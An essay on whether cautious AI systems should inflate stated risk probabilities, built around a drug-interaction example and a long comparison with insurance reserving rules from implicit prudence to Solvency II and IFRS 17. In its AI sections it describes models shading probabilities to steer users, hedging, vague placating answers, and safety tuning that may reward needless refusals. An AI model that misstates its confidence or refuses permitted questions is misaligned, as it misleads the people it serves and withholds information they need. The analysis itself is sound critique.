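# Should cautious AI systems shade their stated probabilities or keep belief separate from decision?

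## Two places to put caution

An AI system that answers questions about risk usually gives its user an estimate of how likely some harm is and advice about what to do. If the system acts by itself, the action takes the place of the advice. A developer who wants the system to be cautious can build the caution into the estimate, so that the system states a more alarming or more guarded probability than its evidence supports, or can leave the estimate alone and build the caution into the advice or action. Insurance regulators faced a similar choice about the money that insurers hold against future claims. They moved from estimates with caution hidden inside them to a best estimate with a separate, visible margin. Weather forecasters, doctors and statisticians have also worked on parts of the problem, and supplied much of the vocabulary used to discuss it.

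Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot's language model, on all the evidence it has, puts the chance of a dangerous interaction at 2%. The chatbot can answer "20%", or it can answer "2%, but call a pharmacist before you take both".

The 2% is the model's *credence*, the probability that a person or system assigns to a claim based on its evidence. The *stated probability* is the number given to someone else, and it can differ from the credence. Answering "20%" is *shading*, which means stating a probability that differs from the credence in the direction thought safer. That direction is up for a question about danger, but if the person had asked how likely the combination is to be safe, it would be down, from 98% to perhaps 80%.

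It is less obvious what counts as a credence for a language model than for a person. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) use a workable procedure in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They give the model the evidence without mentioning actions or payoffs, ask for a probability five times, and average the answers. Then they start a new conversation with the same evidence plus the stakes, and check whether the probability changes. It shouldn't, because how much harm a bad interaction would do is not evidence about whether one will happen, but it often did in the small models they tested. The procedure would miss the bias of a model trained to inflate every medical risk, because its answer to the neutral question would be inflated too.

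### When 2% is enough to act

Whether a 2% probability justifies a phone call depends on the *losses*, which are numbers for how bad each combination of action and outcome is. Let C be the loss from a needless precaution and M the loss from a missed harm.

| | The medicines interact | They do not interact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the pharmacist | 0 | C |
| Take both without calling | M | 0 |

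If the probability of an interaction is p, calling has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and not calling has an expected loss of pM. Calling is better when pM > (1 − p)C. Collecting the terms in p gives p(C + M) > C, and so

p > C / (C + M).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which the precaution becomes the better choice. Suppose a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wasted call, so that M = 99C. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1%. At a credence of 2%, the expected loss in units of C is 0.98 for calling and 1.98 for not calling, so the precaution is already the better choice without shading the probability.

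The top left entry is zero, even though the call takes ten minutes whether or not the medicines interact, because each entry measures how far an action falls short of the best action in that situation. If a call always carries a loss of 1 and an interaction that nobody prevents carries a loss of 100, then C is 1, M is 99, and the threshold is still 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that multiplying every entry by the same positive constant changes no decision, and that a two-by-two table of this kind has really only one free quantity. So it is enough to say how many wasted calls are as bad as one missed interaction, without putting a price on a hospital stay.

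The formula also explains why it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, a college must decide whether to give academic support to a student who might drop out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The college should therefore support a student whose risk of dropping out is above 9%, even if the student will probably stay.

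Doctors have used this reasoning for decades, but with testing as a third option. That fits the medicine case, because the point of calling a pharmacist is to find something out. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, the other between testing and treating straight away. The expected costs in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) make both easy to work out for a pharmacist who is never wrong. Suppose the call has a cost of 1, an interaction that nobody prevents a cost of 100, and going without the second medicine for no reason a cost of 5. The person should then take both medicines if the probability of an interaction is below 1%, leave out the second without calling if it is above 80%, and call if it is in between.

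### Calibration and the score for a shaded forecast

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether "2%" was a good estimate, but it becomes possible over many answers. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. Here is an invented record for a model whose credences are well calibrated, along with the probabilities it might state if it shaded them.

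| Credence | Pairs of medicines | Pairs that interact | Observed frequency | Stated after shading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 90% |

The first and fourth columns agree when the probabilities aren't shaded. With shading, someone who looks up the thousand pairs marked "20%" finds 20 interactions instead of the 200 that label implies.

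A forecast needs more than calibration to be useful. In this record, 47 of 1,110 pairs interact, so a model that stated 4% for every pair would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone work out which pairs to worry about. Brier (1950) made the same point about rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*: the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%, but a forecaster needs enough skill to justify them.

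Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, had a more practical worry as well. A forecaster who knows how his superiors will grade him may study the grading instead of the weather, and forecast something he does not expect. He wanted a grade that would give no reason to do this. In the form now usual, the Brier score for one forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" and so comes out twice as large.)

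What score should our model expect? Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the general expression. With credence q and stated probability s, the expected Brier score is

(1 − q)s² + q(1 − s)².

If a model has a credence of 2% and states 2%, its expected Brier score is 0.98 × 0.0004 + 0.02 × 0.9604 = 0.0196. If it states 20% instead, the score is 0.98 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.64 = 0.0520, more than two and a half times as bad. For a credence q and a stated probability s, the expected score simplifies to q(1 − q) + (s − q)². The first term comes from not knowing the answer, and it is the same whatever the model states. The second is the square of the gap between credence and statement, here 0.18² = 0.0324, and it is zero only when the model states its actual credence.

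A scoring rule with this property is *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect to score at least as well by stating their true credence as by stating anything else. It is *strictly proper* if they expect every other statement to score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such rules encourage forecasters to be honest as well as careful. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between statement and outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 2% expects a penalty of 0.039 from stating 2% and 0.020 from stating zero, so the score rewards rounding small dangers down to nothing.

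### What shading is not

In the medicine case shading is hard to tell from *hedging towards the middle*, which means stating a probability nearer to 50% than the credence, whichever direction is safer. Both push 2% upwards. Change the credence to 90% and they come apart. Shading might now give 97%. Hedging might give 70%, which makes a probable danger sound less probable. A model that has merely learned to sound unsure will overstate unlikely harms and understate likely ones, and only the first of those errors is on the side of caution. (Jolliffe and Stephenson, following older work on weather forecasts, use "hedging" for any gap between belief and forecast, which covers both habits.)

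A vague statement such as "There may be some risk" contains no false number, but one listener will take it to mean 2% and another 40%. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models treats deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they are meant to placate someone or avoid controversy, but it allows Claude to decline to share an opinion. That distinction seems right, because someone who gets an open refusal at least knows that they haven't been given a number.

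Refusing to give a number is a form of *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act. Abstention should be counted among the available actions, and it has its own losses because the person may guess instead. Sometimes it is still the best choice. Anthropic gives the example of a patient with a difficult diagnosis who may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to succeed. A system can also abstain from a decision and still report the probability. In one of their experiments, Yamin and colleagues hide one of the two losses, so there is no threshold for deciding. The correct response is to report the probability, say which loss is missing and make no decision.

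Reporting honest uncertainty is not shading. If one of the medicines is new and there is little evidence about it, a model might state 2% because that is its actual credence, even though a long safety record would have brought it down to 0.1%. The model can also add, without shading, that reading the package leaflet could change the figure a lot. If the interactions it puts at 2% turn out to happen 15% of the time, it should raise its credence, and stating the higher number is then a correction. A rough test for all these cases is whether the model would give the same number if the answer had no consequences.

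### Why safety tuning might reward a shaded number

Developers first pre-train a chatbot's model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, then shape its behaviour in later stages. In one common method, people (or other models standing in for them) compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Safety tuning* is the part of this later training meant to prevent harmful answers and actions, and it produces a *safety-tuned model*. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither pre-training nor training on preferences requires calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Graders compare answers to one question at a time, but calibration can be measured only over many. When the question is about a possibly fatal mixture, "2%" can look complacent and "20%"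 responsible, while "I can't say, please ask your doctor" looks safest. If graders even slightly prefer answers that look safer, training will make the model more likely to give them. This argument from incentives does not by itself establish that any model shades its probabilities.

Training can also improve calibration. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a reward that penalises both confident wrong answers and correct answers given with needlessly low confidence. On a model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) had made calibration worse than in the starting model, and the new reward improved it substantially without reducing accuracy. The tests were question-answering and mathematics problems, where a grader can mark the answer, whereas the correct answer about a drug interaction is seldom available in time.

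Two of the leading developers have published rules that favor stating confidence accurately over shading it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, requires the assistant to be forthright about its confidence and rules out misleading people by omission, though explicit instructions can override that default. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". These rules state what the developers intend, but graders may reward something else in practice.

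### The two positions

The case for shading is that it may protect people who would misread a low probability. Most people don't compare expected losses. Someone told "2%" may well hear "no", take both medicines and never reach the sentence about the pharmacist, and in this example that mistake is 99 times as bad as a wasted call. The number may be the only part of the answer that changes what they do. A defender of shading can accept everything above about proper scores and still argue that they measure the wrong thing. The Brier score penalises a forecast 18 points too high exactly as much as one 18 points too low, but the two errors have very different consequences for the person with the medicines. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes consistency, the agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, from value, the benefit that users get from the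 forecast. In these terms, a defender of shading thinks a cautious system should give up some consistency to get more value.

The case for keeping belief and decision apart is that the threshold already includes the caution. The unequal losses lowered it to 1%, so a model that also raises the 2% to 20% counts them twice. This does little harm to the person in the example, who should call either way. But suppose someone else asks the same question, and for them going without the second medicine is itself risky, there is no pharmacist to ask, and a needless omission does a ninth as much harm as a missed interaction. Their threshold is 10%. They should take the medicine given the model's honest estimate of 2%, but the shaded 20% would lead them to go without it, which is the wrong choice on the model's own evidence. They can't correct for the shading because they don't know that it is there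 or how large it is.

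## Insurance estimates with caution hidden inside

For decades European law required life insurers to shade their estimates of their *technical provisions*, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims, benefits and expenses on policies it has already sold. An insurer's surplus is whatever it owns beyond its provisions. Supervisors require a minimum surplus so that policyholders still get paid in a bad year.

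To calculate a provision, an actuary must forecast how many policyholders will die and when, what the insurer's investments will earn, and what the policies will cost to run. A *best estimate* is the probability-weighted average of possible future payments, with no caution added. A prudent basis makes each assumption somewhat pessimistic, which increases the provision. This is *implicit prudence* because the caution is part of the assumptions, and nobody can tell from the result how much was added.

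### The rule in Article 20

Article 20 of the European Union's *Directive 2002/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) required life insurers to use a "sufficiently prudent" valuation and added that "a prudent valuation is not a 'best estimate' valuation". Their reserves had to include "an appropriate margin for adverse deviation of the relevant factors", in case deaths, interest or costs turned out worse than expected. The directive mostly left the size of that margin to national supervisors and the firms.

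It was more definite about interest. Money set aside today earns interest before the insurer pays it out, so an actuary who assumes a lower rate has to set more aside. For policies that guaranteed a rate of interest, the most widely used option capped the assumed rate at 60% of the yield on government bonds. If bonds yield 5%, the cap is 3%. A promise to pay £100,000 in 20 years then requires about £55,400 today, compared with £37,700 at the full 5%. For a promise due in five years, the cap raises the amount from £78,400 to £86,300. The cap adds 47% to the amount set aside for the first promise and 10% for the second, so the overall increase for an insurer with thousands of policies depends on their mix of lengths.

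The assumed death rates and expenses also had to be prudent, though without a fixed cap. The directive let insurers allow for expenses implicitly, for instance by counting future premiums only after subtracting management charges. The European Union also required a prudent value for the assets that backed the provisions, which added a second layer of caution. Insurers had to publish their methods and assumptions, so a reader could find out that a firm had assumed 3% interest, but not what it expected to earn.

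Insurers of cars, buildings and legal liability face a different problem, because they may wait years to learn the cost of an accident that has already happened. They often built in caution by ignoring interest, so a claim they expected to settle for £100,000 in ten years was recorded as £100,000 in the accounts. According to *Leverage and Reinsurance Effects on Loss Reserves* (Veprauskaite and Adams, 2018), American rules prohibited insurers from discounting, which means reducing the money set aside for a claim to allow for future interest, while British rules allowed some discounting.

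### Two cautious death rates for the same people

Suppose the best estimate is that 1% of a group of people will die this year. An insurer that has sold them life cover loses money if more of them die, so a prudent rate is higher, perhaps 1.2%. If it has sold them annuities, which pay an income for life, it loses money if fewer die, so a prudent rate is lower, perhaps 0.8%. For 10,000 people, leaving out interest and expenses, the provisions for one year look like this.

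| | At 1% (best estimate) | At 1.2% | At 0.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life cover: £100,000 for each person who dies | £10.0 million | £12.0 million | £8.0 million |
| Annuities: £10,000 for each person still alive at the end of the year | £99.0 million | £98.8 million | £99.2 million |

No single rate is prudent for both life cover and annuities. An insurer that used 1.2% for both would set aside £200,000 less for its annuities than even a best estimate requires. Moving the rate by 0.2 percentage points also adds a margin of 20% on the life cover but only 0.2% on the annuities, though the annuity margin grows over the many years that an annuity runs.

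If the same 10,000 people hold both policies, the insurer sets aside £12.0 million for one, assuming 120 of them die in the year, and £99.2 million for the other, assuming only 80 die. Both assumptions cannot be true in the same year, so the insurer would never need both sums in full. Article 20 required a separate calculation for each contract, so the actuary could not reduce the total to reflect that a loss on one policy would bring a gain on the other.

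Someone who wanted the actual death rate, perhaps to plan hospital beds, could use neither figure. The actuary at least knows which policy each rate is for, but a chatbot asked for a death rate may not know whether the user has life cover or a pension in mind.

### Why the method lasted

The prudent basis was easy to use. It needed a mortality table, an interest rate and an allowance for costs, and nobody had to say how uncertain any of them was. A 2005 trial called QIS1, run by the committee of European insurance supervisors (CEIOPS), showed how difficult the alternative was. CEIOPS's *QIS1 spreadsheet guidance* asked insurers for their existing provisions, a best estimate, and the 75th and 90th percentiles, the amounts that would be enough in 75% and 90% of possible outcomes.

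According to CEIOPS's *QIS1 Summary Report* (2006), most participating firms could supply a best estimate, but only about two-thirds could supply the percentiles. Among life insurers, the share was 25% in France and 13% in Austria. Some supervisors thought life insurers would need years of staff time to build the systems. Several participants also objected on principle, because they thought any particular confidence level was arbitrary and doubted that anyone could know it. One national report mentioned the danger of "a false image of control". That worry is reasonable, since the quality of a percentile depends on the model of uncertainty used to calculate it. A firm that uses a pessimistic interest rate does not need such a model.

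The European Commission's *Report of the working group on life assurance* (2002) also sets out an argument for requiring caution in each assumption separately. The group, made up of experts from nine countries' supervisors and an actuary, considered asking firms only for an overall level of prudence. But it saw an advantage in checking every assumption, because then a firm could not use a very cautious interest rate to make up for an outdated mortality table.

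The cushion also helped whichever assumption turned out to be wrong, even if nobody had foreseen the error. In most of the countries the group looked at, low assumed interest rates had helped to protect insurers when annuity holders lived longer than the tables predicted. But the protection lasted only as long as real interest rates stayed well above the assumed ones.

### How much caution there was

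The European Commission's working group preferred to check each assumption separately, but conceded that this doesn't directly answer the main supervisory question of how prudent the provisions are overall. It also thought the 60% rule could give insurers "a false impression of security". In most countries that used the rule, an insurer kept the interest rate it had assumed when it sold the policy. Suppose it assumed 3% when bonds yielded 5%, and yields later fell to 2.5%. As its old bonds matured and it reinvested at the lower yield, the once-prudent 3% would become optimistic. The directive required an extra provision once investment returns could no longer cover the guarantees, but several members of the group thought this would come too late.

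QIS1 was an attempt to measure the cushion. For most firms and most classes of business, the best estimate plus a margin came to less than the existing provisions, so the provisions were generally cautious. In non-life insurance, the best estimate was 81.5% of existing provisions in France and 82.7% in the Netherlands, which makes the two countries seem about equally cautious. But without any allowance for future interest, the figures were 88.5% and 96.1%. Most of the Dutch cushion therefore came from ignoring interest, while well over half of the French one presumably came from cautious estimates of the claims. (The samples behind the two sets of figures may differ a little.) A long fall in interest rates would have used up much more of the Dutch cushion than of the French.

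Whether French life insurers' provisions contained a cushion depended on how they defined their best estimate. It was 78.2% of existing provisions if it left out the bonuses they expected to add to policies in future, and 101.6% if it included them. Similarly, among the few British non-life insurers that said how confident they were that their provisions would be enough, those that allowed for interest gave a figure above 99%, and those that did not gave 80 to 85%.

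A supervisor who can't tell how cautious one firm is will find it even harder to compare two. The next table shows CEIOPS's results for individual non-life insurers in four countries. Each figure is the amount needed to cover 75% of outcomes, as a percentage of what the firm already held, so a lower figure means a larger safety margin.

| | Lowest firm | Average | Highest firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
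| Netherlands | 82.7% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| France | 70.9% | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| United Kingdom | 59.0% | 82.2% | 108.2% |
| Norway | 58.2% | 92.3% | 114.3% |

One British firm held about 69% more than this standard required, and another held about 8% less. Both firms' provisions met the British rules of the time. The Dutch figures show that a prudent basis can produce similar cushions, at least among a handful of firms.

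These numbers are rough. CEIOPS warned that they did not represent Europe as a whole, and attributed some of the spread to differences in the business firms wrote. Observers in a news report, *QIS1 results inconclusive*, thought the trial had little value for comparing countries because firms used such different methods. Even so, a supervisor who saw only the existing provisions could not have distinguished a cautious firm from one with unusual business.

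Differences in the rules also made it hard to compare countries. Denmark changed its maximum interest rate daily and applied it to policies that insurers had already sold, whereas Germany generally kept the rate at which the insurer had priced the policy. The working group also asked for the same annuity, for a 60-year-old man, to be calculated in 15 countries, and the results varied widely. Some of the variation came from real differences in life expectancy and costs, but the group suspected that countries were also putting their prudence into different assumptions.

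### Smoothing profits

A cushion of unknown size also lets managers make the business look steadier than it is. Suppose an insurer expects this year's claims to cost £100 million. If the year is good, it can set aside £110 million, which lowers its profit by £10 million. In a later bad year, it can decide that it no longer needs the extra £10 million and count the money as profit. The managers can defend the figure both times, because the law required prudence without specifying how much.

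Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Browne, Ju and Lei, in *Reinsurance Purchases, Contingent Commission Payments and Insurer Reserve Estimation*, read the earlier studies as evidence that insurers adjust their provisions to reduce tax and smooth income. *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014) describes the same studies as giving no strong support to the idea that insurers smooth income. Its own analysis of American data from 1991 to 2012 bears on the question only indirectly, by showing that insurers with riskier investments made larger errors in their provisions.

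One difficulty is that researchers can only measure this caution in hindsight, by comparing the amount an insurer originally set aside with a later figure, usually from about five years on. Veprauskaite and Adams did this for 151 British non-life insurers between 1991 and 2005. On average the firms had set aside too much, by 1.4% of total assets if the later figure was the insurer's own revised estimate, and by 2% if it was the amount paid by then. The second measure tends to make insurers look more cautious, because some claims are still unpaid after five years. Claims made up about 70% of assets in the average firm, so the excess was very roughly 2 to 3% of the amount set aside.

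An average excess of that size could come from honest prudence, smoothing, or a run of years with fewer claims than expected. Each firm published a single figure, so researchers have to infer both its best estimate and the amount it added for caution. If firms had published the two separately, researchers could have compared the estimates with what happened and checked whether the added amounts rose and fell with profits.

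### Weak firms and the missing cushion

An insurer in trouble has a stronger reason to adjust its provisions. It might have assets of £100 million and provisions of £95 million, of which £5 million is hidden caution. Its surplus is then £5 million, but its supervisor requires £8 million. If it moves its assumptions back to a best estimate, provisions fall to £90 million and the surplus rises to £10 million. It now meets the requirement, though no money has come in and its policyholders have lost a safety margin they didn't know they had.

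Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, tested this on American insurers. She found that managers of financially weak firms biased their estimates of claims downwards relative to other insurers, after accounting for economic conditions outside the firms' control. Because this finding is relative, weak firms may still set aside more than a best estimate, but they add less caution than other insurers even though they are the most likely to need it.

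Veprauskaite and Adams also found that weak British insurers understated their provisions, but that insurers with claims of around 90% of their assets overstated them. They attribute the overstatement to pressure from the regulator, which could make a fragile firm raise more money or set more aside. The simple averages do not show the pattern clearly. The most indebted quarter of firms had the smallest average errors, but some of them set aside far too much and others far too little. The main finding therefore depends on the regressions that separate these effects.

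They also found smaller errors at firms that passed more of their risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. One explanation they offer is that reinsurers watch how their customers underwrite and settle claims. Someone who can see how an estimate is made may be able to keep it accurate, but ordinary policyholders had no such access.

### What Equitable Life left out

The collapse of Equitable Life in 2000 showed that a valuation could pass a prudent test and still omit some of the largest payments a firm expected to make. Baranoff and O'Brien (2016) tell the history in *Equitable Life U.K.* Equitable, founded in 1762, was a mutual, meaning that its policyholders owned it. It mostly sold pensions that built up a guaranteed fund. At retirement Equitable added a final bonus, which it did not guarantee but did include in the value it reported to each policyholder every year. Many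 policies sold between 1957 and 1988 also guaranteed the rate for converting the fund into an income, typically £10 a year for every £100. Equitable charged nothing extra for this guarantee.

In 1993 market rates fell below the guaranteed ones, and Equitable began to cut the final bonus of anyone who used the guarantee. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case* reproduces an example that Equitable's actuary gave its directors in 1998. A policyholder has £80,000 in guaranteed benefits and a final bonus of £20,000. At a market rate of 9%, the full £100,000 buys £9,000 a year. The guaranteed rate of 10% would give £10,000 a year, so Equitable cuts the bonus to £10,000, and 10% of the remaining £90,000 is again £9,000. The guarantee raises the policyholder's income only if the market rate is below 8%.

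In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the practice was unlawful. The actuary had told directors two years earlier that paying the guarantees on full funds could cost up to about £1.5 billion. He planned a reserve of around £100 million because he assumed the bonus cuts would continue.

Equitable's official returns, which Baranoff and O'Brien summarise, included no liability for the guarantees in 1997, but a net liability of £784 million in 1998 and £1,823 million in 2000. Equitable still met its minimum capital requirement at the end of 2000, with £411 million to spare, but that calculation counted £1,000 million of future profits as if the society already had them. Without those profits, it would have been £589 million short.

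The valuation also left out the final bonuses. *Equitable Life Members*, a policyholder's paper, explains that Equitable treated these bonuses as covered by any assets above its provisions and, until 1998, the guarantees as covered by cuts to the bonuses. On this reasoning, neither needed its own provision. However prudent the interest rate and mortality table were, they applied only to the benefits that the valuation included.

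Lord Penrose, a judge, led the official inquiry, and a Treasury minister summarized his *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004) to Parliament on the day it came out (Hansard, 2004). The court case triggered the crisis, but Penrose did not think claims of £1.5 billion should by themselves have brought down a society with £32 billion. The deeper cause was that Equitable had for years awarded bonuses that its assets could not cover. By the end of 2000, policies that paid out more than their share had cost the fund £1.8 billion. The government department then in charge had thought it would be "over cautious" to require insurers to set money aside for final bonuses.

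Implicit prudence was not solely to blame. Penrose held the society itself mainly responsible, and found that its former managers had concealed doubtful valuation practices from the board and the regulators. Managers willing to do that could also have falsified a best estimate. But the Health Service Ombudsman, who investigated complaints against the regulators, found that they had failed to question how Equitable calculated its solvency. They may have been less inclined to ask because Equitable had passed a test that everyone took to be cautious. The UK Government later accepted findings of maladministration over the interest rate in the returns for 1990 to 1993.

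The Financial Services Authority, by then the UK regulator, responded with what it called "realistic" reporting and had made the main changes by 2005. Insurers with this kind of business now had to set money aside for the final bonuses they expected to pay, and the regulator began phasing out the credit for future profits. The prudent valuation remained. The European Commission's working group described plans under which an insurer would value its bonuses, guarantees and options realistically, and hold extra capital if the total exceeded its prudent liabilities plus the required solvency margin.

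QIS1 gives a small check on the result. For British life insurers, the best estimate including future bonuses was 100.4% of the old statutory provisions, and the 90th percentile was 102.3%. CEIOPS noted that the percentages would have been just below 100 if measured against the new realistic figures.

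## A best estimate with a separate margin

Since January 2016, European insurers have had to calculate their expected payments and their allowance for uncertainty separately. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known as Solvency II, ended the prudent valuation under Article 20. Its Article 77 defines technical provisions as the sum of a best estimate and a *risk margin*. Insurers must calculate the best estimate from "realistic assumptions" and discount it at a risk-free interest rate. The risk margin raises the total to the amount another insurer would be expected to require to take over the policies and pay the claims.

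In the earlier example of 10,000 people who hold both life cover and annuities, the actuary using the old method assumed 120 deaths for the life cover and 80 for the annuities. Under Article 77 the actuary assumes 100 for both, so the best estimate is £10.0 million for the life cover plus £99.0 million for the annuities. Someone planning hospital beds could now use the actuary's death rate, because it is the rate the actuary believes.

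The new margin depends on the capital requirement for the whole business, so it can also reflect how life cover and annuities offset each other. Twenty extra deaths would cost the insurer £2.0 million more on the life cover but save it £0.2 million on the annuities, a net loss of £1.8 million. The two prudent death rates together added £2.2 million.

A realistic estimate also has to be complete. Solvency II requires insurers to include the bonuses they expect to pay, even those they have not guaranteed, and to value the guarantees and options in their policies. Equitable Life's valuation had left out both.

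The law makes one exception to this separation. If a financial instrument reliably reproduces the payments on a policy, the insurer uses the instrument's market price and adds no margin. For example, if a policy pays the value of a unit in a share fund, the unit's price already includes what buyers demand for bearing the risk. The law therefore accepts a single number that combines the estimate and the margin when outsiders can look that number up.

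Policyholders get most of their protection from another amount, the *Solvency Capital Requirement*, which is capital that an insurer holds on top of its provisions. Solvency II sets it high enough to absorb the losses of all but the worst year in 200. The risk margin is much smaller and is meant to ensure that if an insurer fails, its provisions are enough to pay a healthy insurer to take over its policies.

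Article 76 still requires insurers to calculate provisions "in a prudent, reliable and objective manner". But an actuary who used that sentence to justify raising the assumed death rate from 1% to 1.2% would break the next article's requirement to use realistic assumptions. The natural reading is that the margin makes the provisions prudent.

### The cost-of-capital formula

An insurer that takes over a block of policies has to hold capital against them until it has paid the last claim. Investors who provide that capital could have earned the risk-free rate elsewhere, and they want something extra for putting their money at risk. The risk margin is the total of those extra payments. If C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on are the capital requirements in successive years, r is the risk-free interest rate and c is the extra return that investors want, then

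margin = c × [C₀/(1 + r) + C₁/(1 + r)² + C₂/(1 + r)³ + …].

Suppose the policies need capital of 100 in the first year, and the requirement falls by 20 a year as claims are settled. Without discounting, the calculation is as follows.

| Year | Capital required | Cost at 6% | Cost at 4.75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 6.00 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 80 | 4.80 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 60 | 3.60 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.40 | 1.90 |
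| 5 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Total | 300 | 18.00 | 14.25 |

With a risk-free rate of 3%, discounting would reduce the 18 to 16.8.

The original Solvency II rules set the rate at 6%. According to *Calculation of technical provisions*, by the European insurance supervisor EIOPA, every insurer must use the same rate, and the authorities must review it periodically. A struggling insurer therefore cannot shrink its provisions by arguing that its own investors would accept 3%. In theory the rate reflects what investors would accept, but insurers seldom sell blocks of policies, so there is no market rate to look up and the figure is largely a regulator's judgement.

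### Margins set by a confidence level

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's *Insurance (prudential standard) determination No. 3 of 2018* requires general insurers to calculate a "central estimate" (the Australian term for a best estimate) and a risk margin for each class of business. Together they must be enough in 75% of outcomes, and the margin must be at least half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average.

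That minimum exists because a percentile can be a poor guide to rare, large losses. Suppose an insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay £10 million and a 99% chance of paying nothing. Its best estimate is £100,000, but the amount that is enough 75% of the time is zero, so the margin is minus £100,000. Half a standard deviation is about £500,000 here, which gives a total of about £600,000. HM Treasury's *IFRS 17 Update*, a British government paper on accounting for public bodies, describes a similar case in which the margin would be negative at any confidence level below 99%.

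That paper concerns an accounting standard, where the margin has a different purpose. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* has governed the published accounts of insurers in most large economies outside the United States since 2023. It also starts from an unbiased average of future payments, discounts it, and adds a "risk adjustment for non-financial risk". The adjustment is the compensation the insurer itself requires for uncertainty about claims, deaths, expenses and the like. Insurers may calculate it however they choose, but they must disclose the confidence level it corresponds to.

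In December 2024, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted a capital standard for large insurance groups that operate in several countries. It set the standard's "margin over current estimate" at the 85th percentile for life business and the 65th for non-life.

We can compare these methods using an insurer with a best estimate of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, assuming that its outcomes follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. An amount that covers 99.5% of outcomes is then 258 above the best estimate. For the cost-of-capital method, we assume that 258 is the first year's capital requirement and that it runs off over five years in the same proportions as before, again without discounting.

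| Method | Margin | Equivalent confidence level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International standard, non-life | 39 | 65% |
| Cost of capital at 6% | 46 | 68% |
| Australia | 67 | 75% |
| International standard, life | 104 | 85% |

All four rows start from the same beliefs about the claims, yet the largest margin is more than two and a half times the smallest. Separating the margin from the estimate therefore does not settle how cautious to be, but it lets a reader see the disagreement and use the last column to convert one answer into another.

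Solvency II gives managers who want a smaller margin less room to choose one by fixing the rate, while IFRS 17 lets the insurer decide but makes it publish a number by which others can judge the decision. Similarly, a regulator could set the action threshold for all AI developers, or each developer could choose its own and publish it.

### The reasons that rule makers gave

Solvency II's recitals, the statements of reasons that open the directive, call for common methods to make provisions more comparable and transparent across Europe. They also call for provisions to be consistent with market values, which is where the idea of a price for taking over the policies comes from. The wide gaps between firms in the QIS1 trial show why comparability mattered to supervisors.

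Accountants had the same complaint. In 2009, staff at the IASB, the board that writes international accounting standards, recommended that insurers use explicit current estimates instead of "locked-in" assumptions fixed when they sold the policy. The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (2022) explains the board's reasoning. Under the earlier standard, accounting practices varied so much between countries and products that investors found it hard to understand or compare insurers' results, and many national methods required no explicit measurement of risk.

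The board's case for an unbiased estimate bears most directly on what an AI system should state. The board wanted estimates of payments and their probabilities to be "neither conservative nor optimistic", and not to be influenced by the intention of "inducing particular behaviour". Shading a medical risk to get someone to call a pharmacist is an attempt to induce particular behaviour, even if the motive is kind. The board objected that biased information cannot faithfully represent what it describes.

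It also gave a practical reason. An insurer that has to state its estimate of the payments separately from any margin has to ask whether circumstances have changed, so it is less likely to miss something. A hidden margin can cover unforeseen errors, but it can also stop people from noticing them.

The board also disliked putting the caution into the interest rate. It considered this appropriate only where the risk grows in proportion to both the size of the liability and the time until payment, and insurance risks often don't grow that way. In a group of unsettled claims, for example, the complicated ones take longest to settle, so the average risk of those that remain can rise over time. Europe's old 60% cap on interest had this weakness, because it added far more to distant promises than to near ones, regardless of how uncertain either was.

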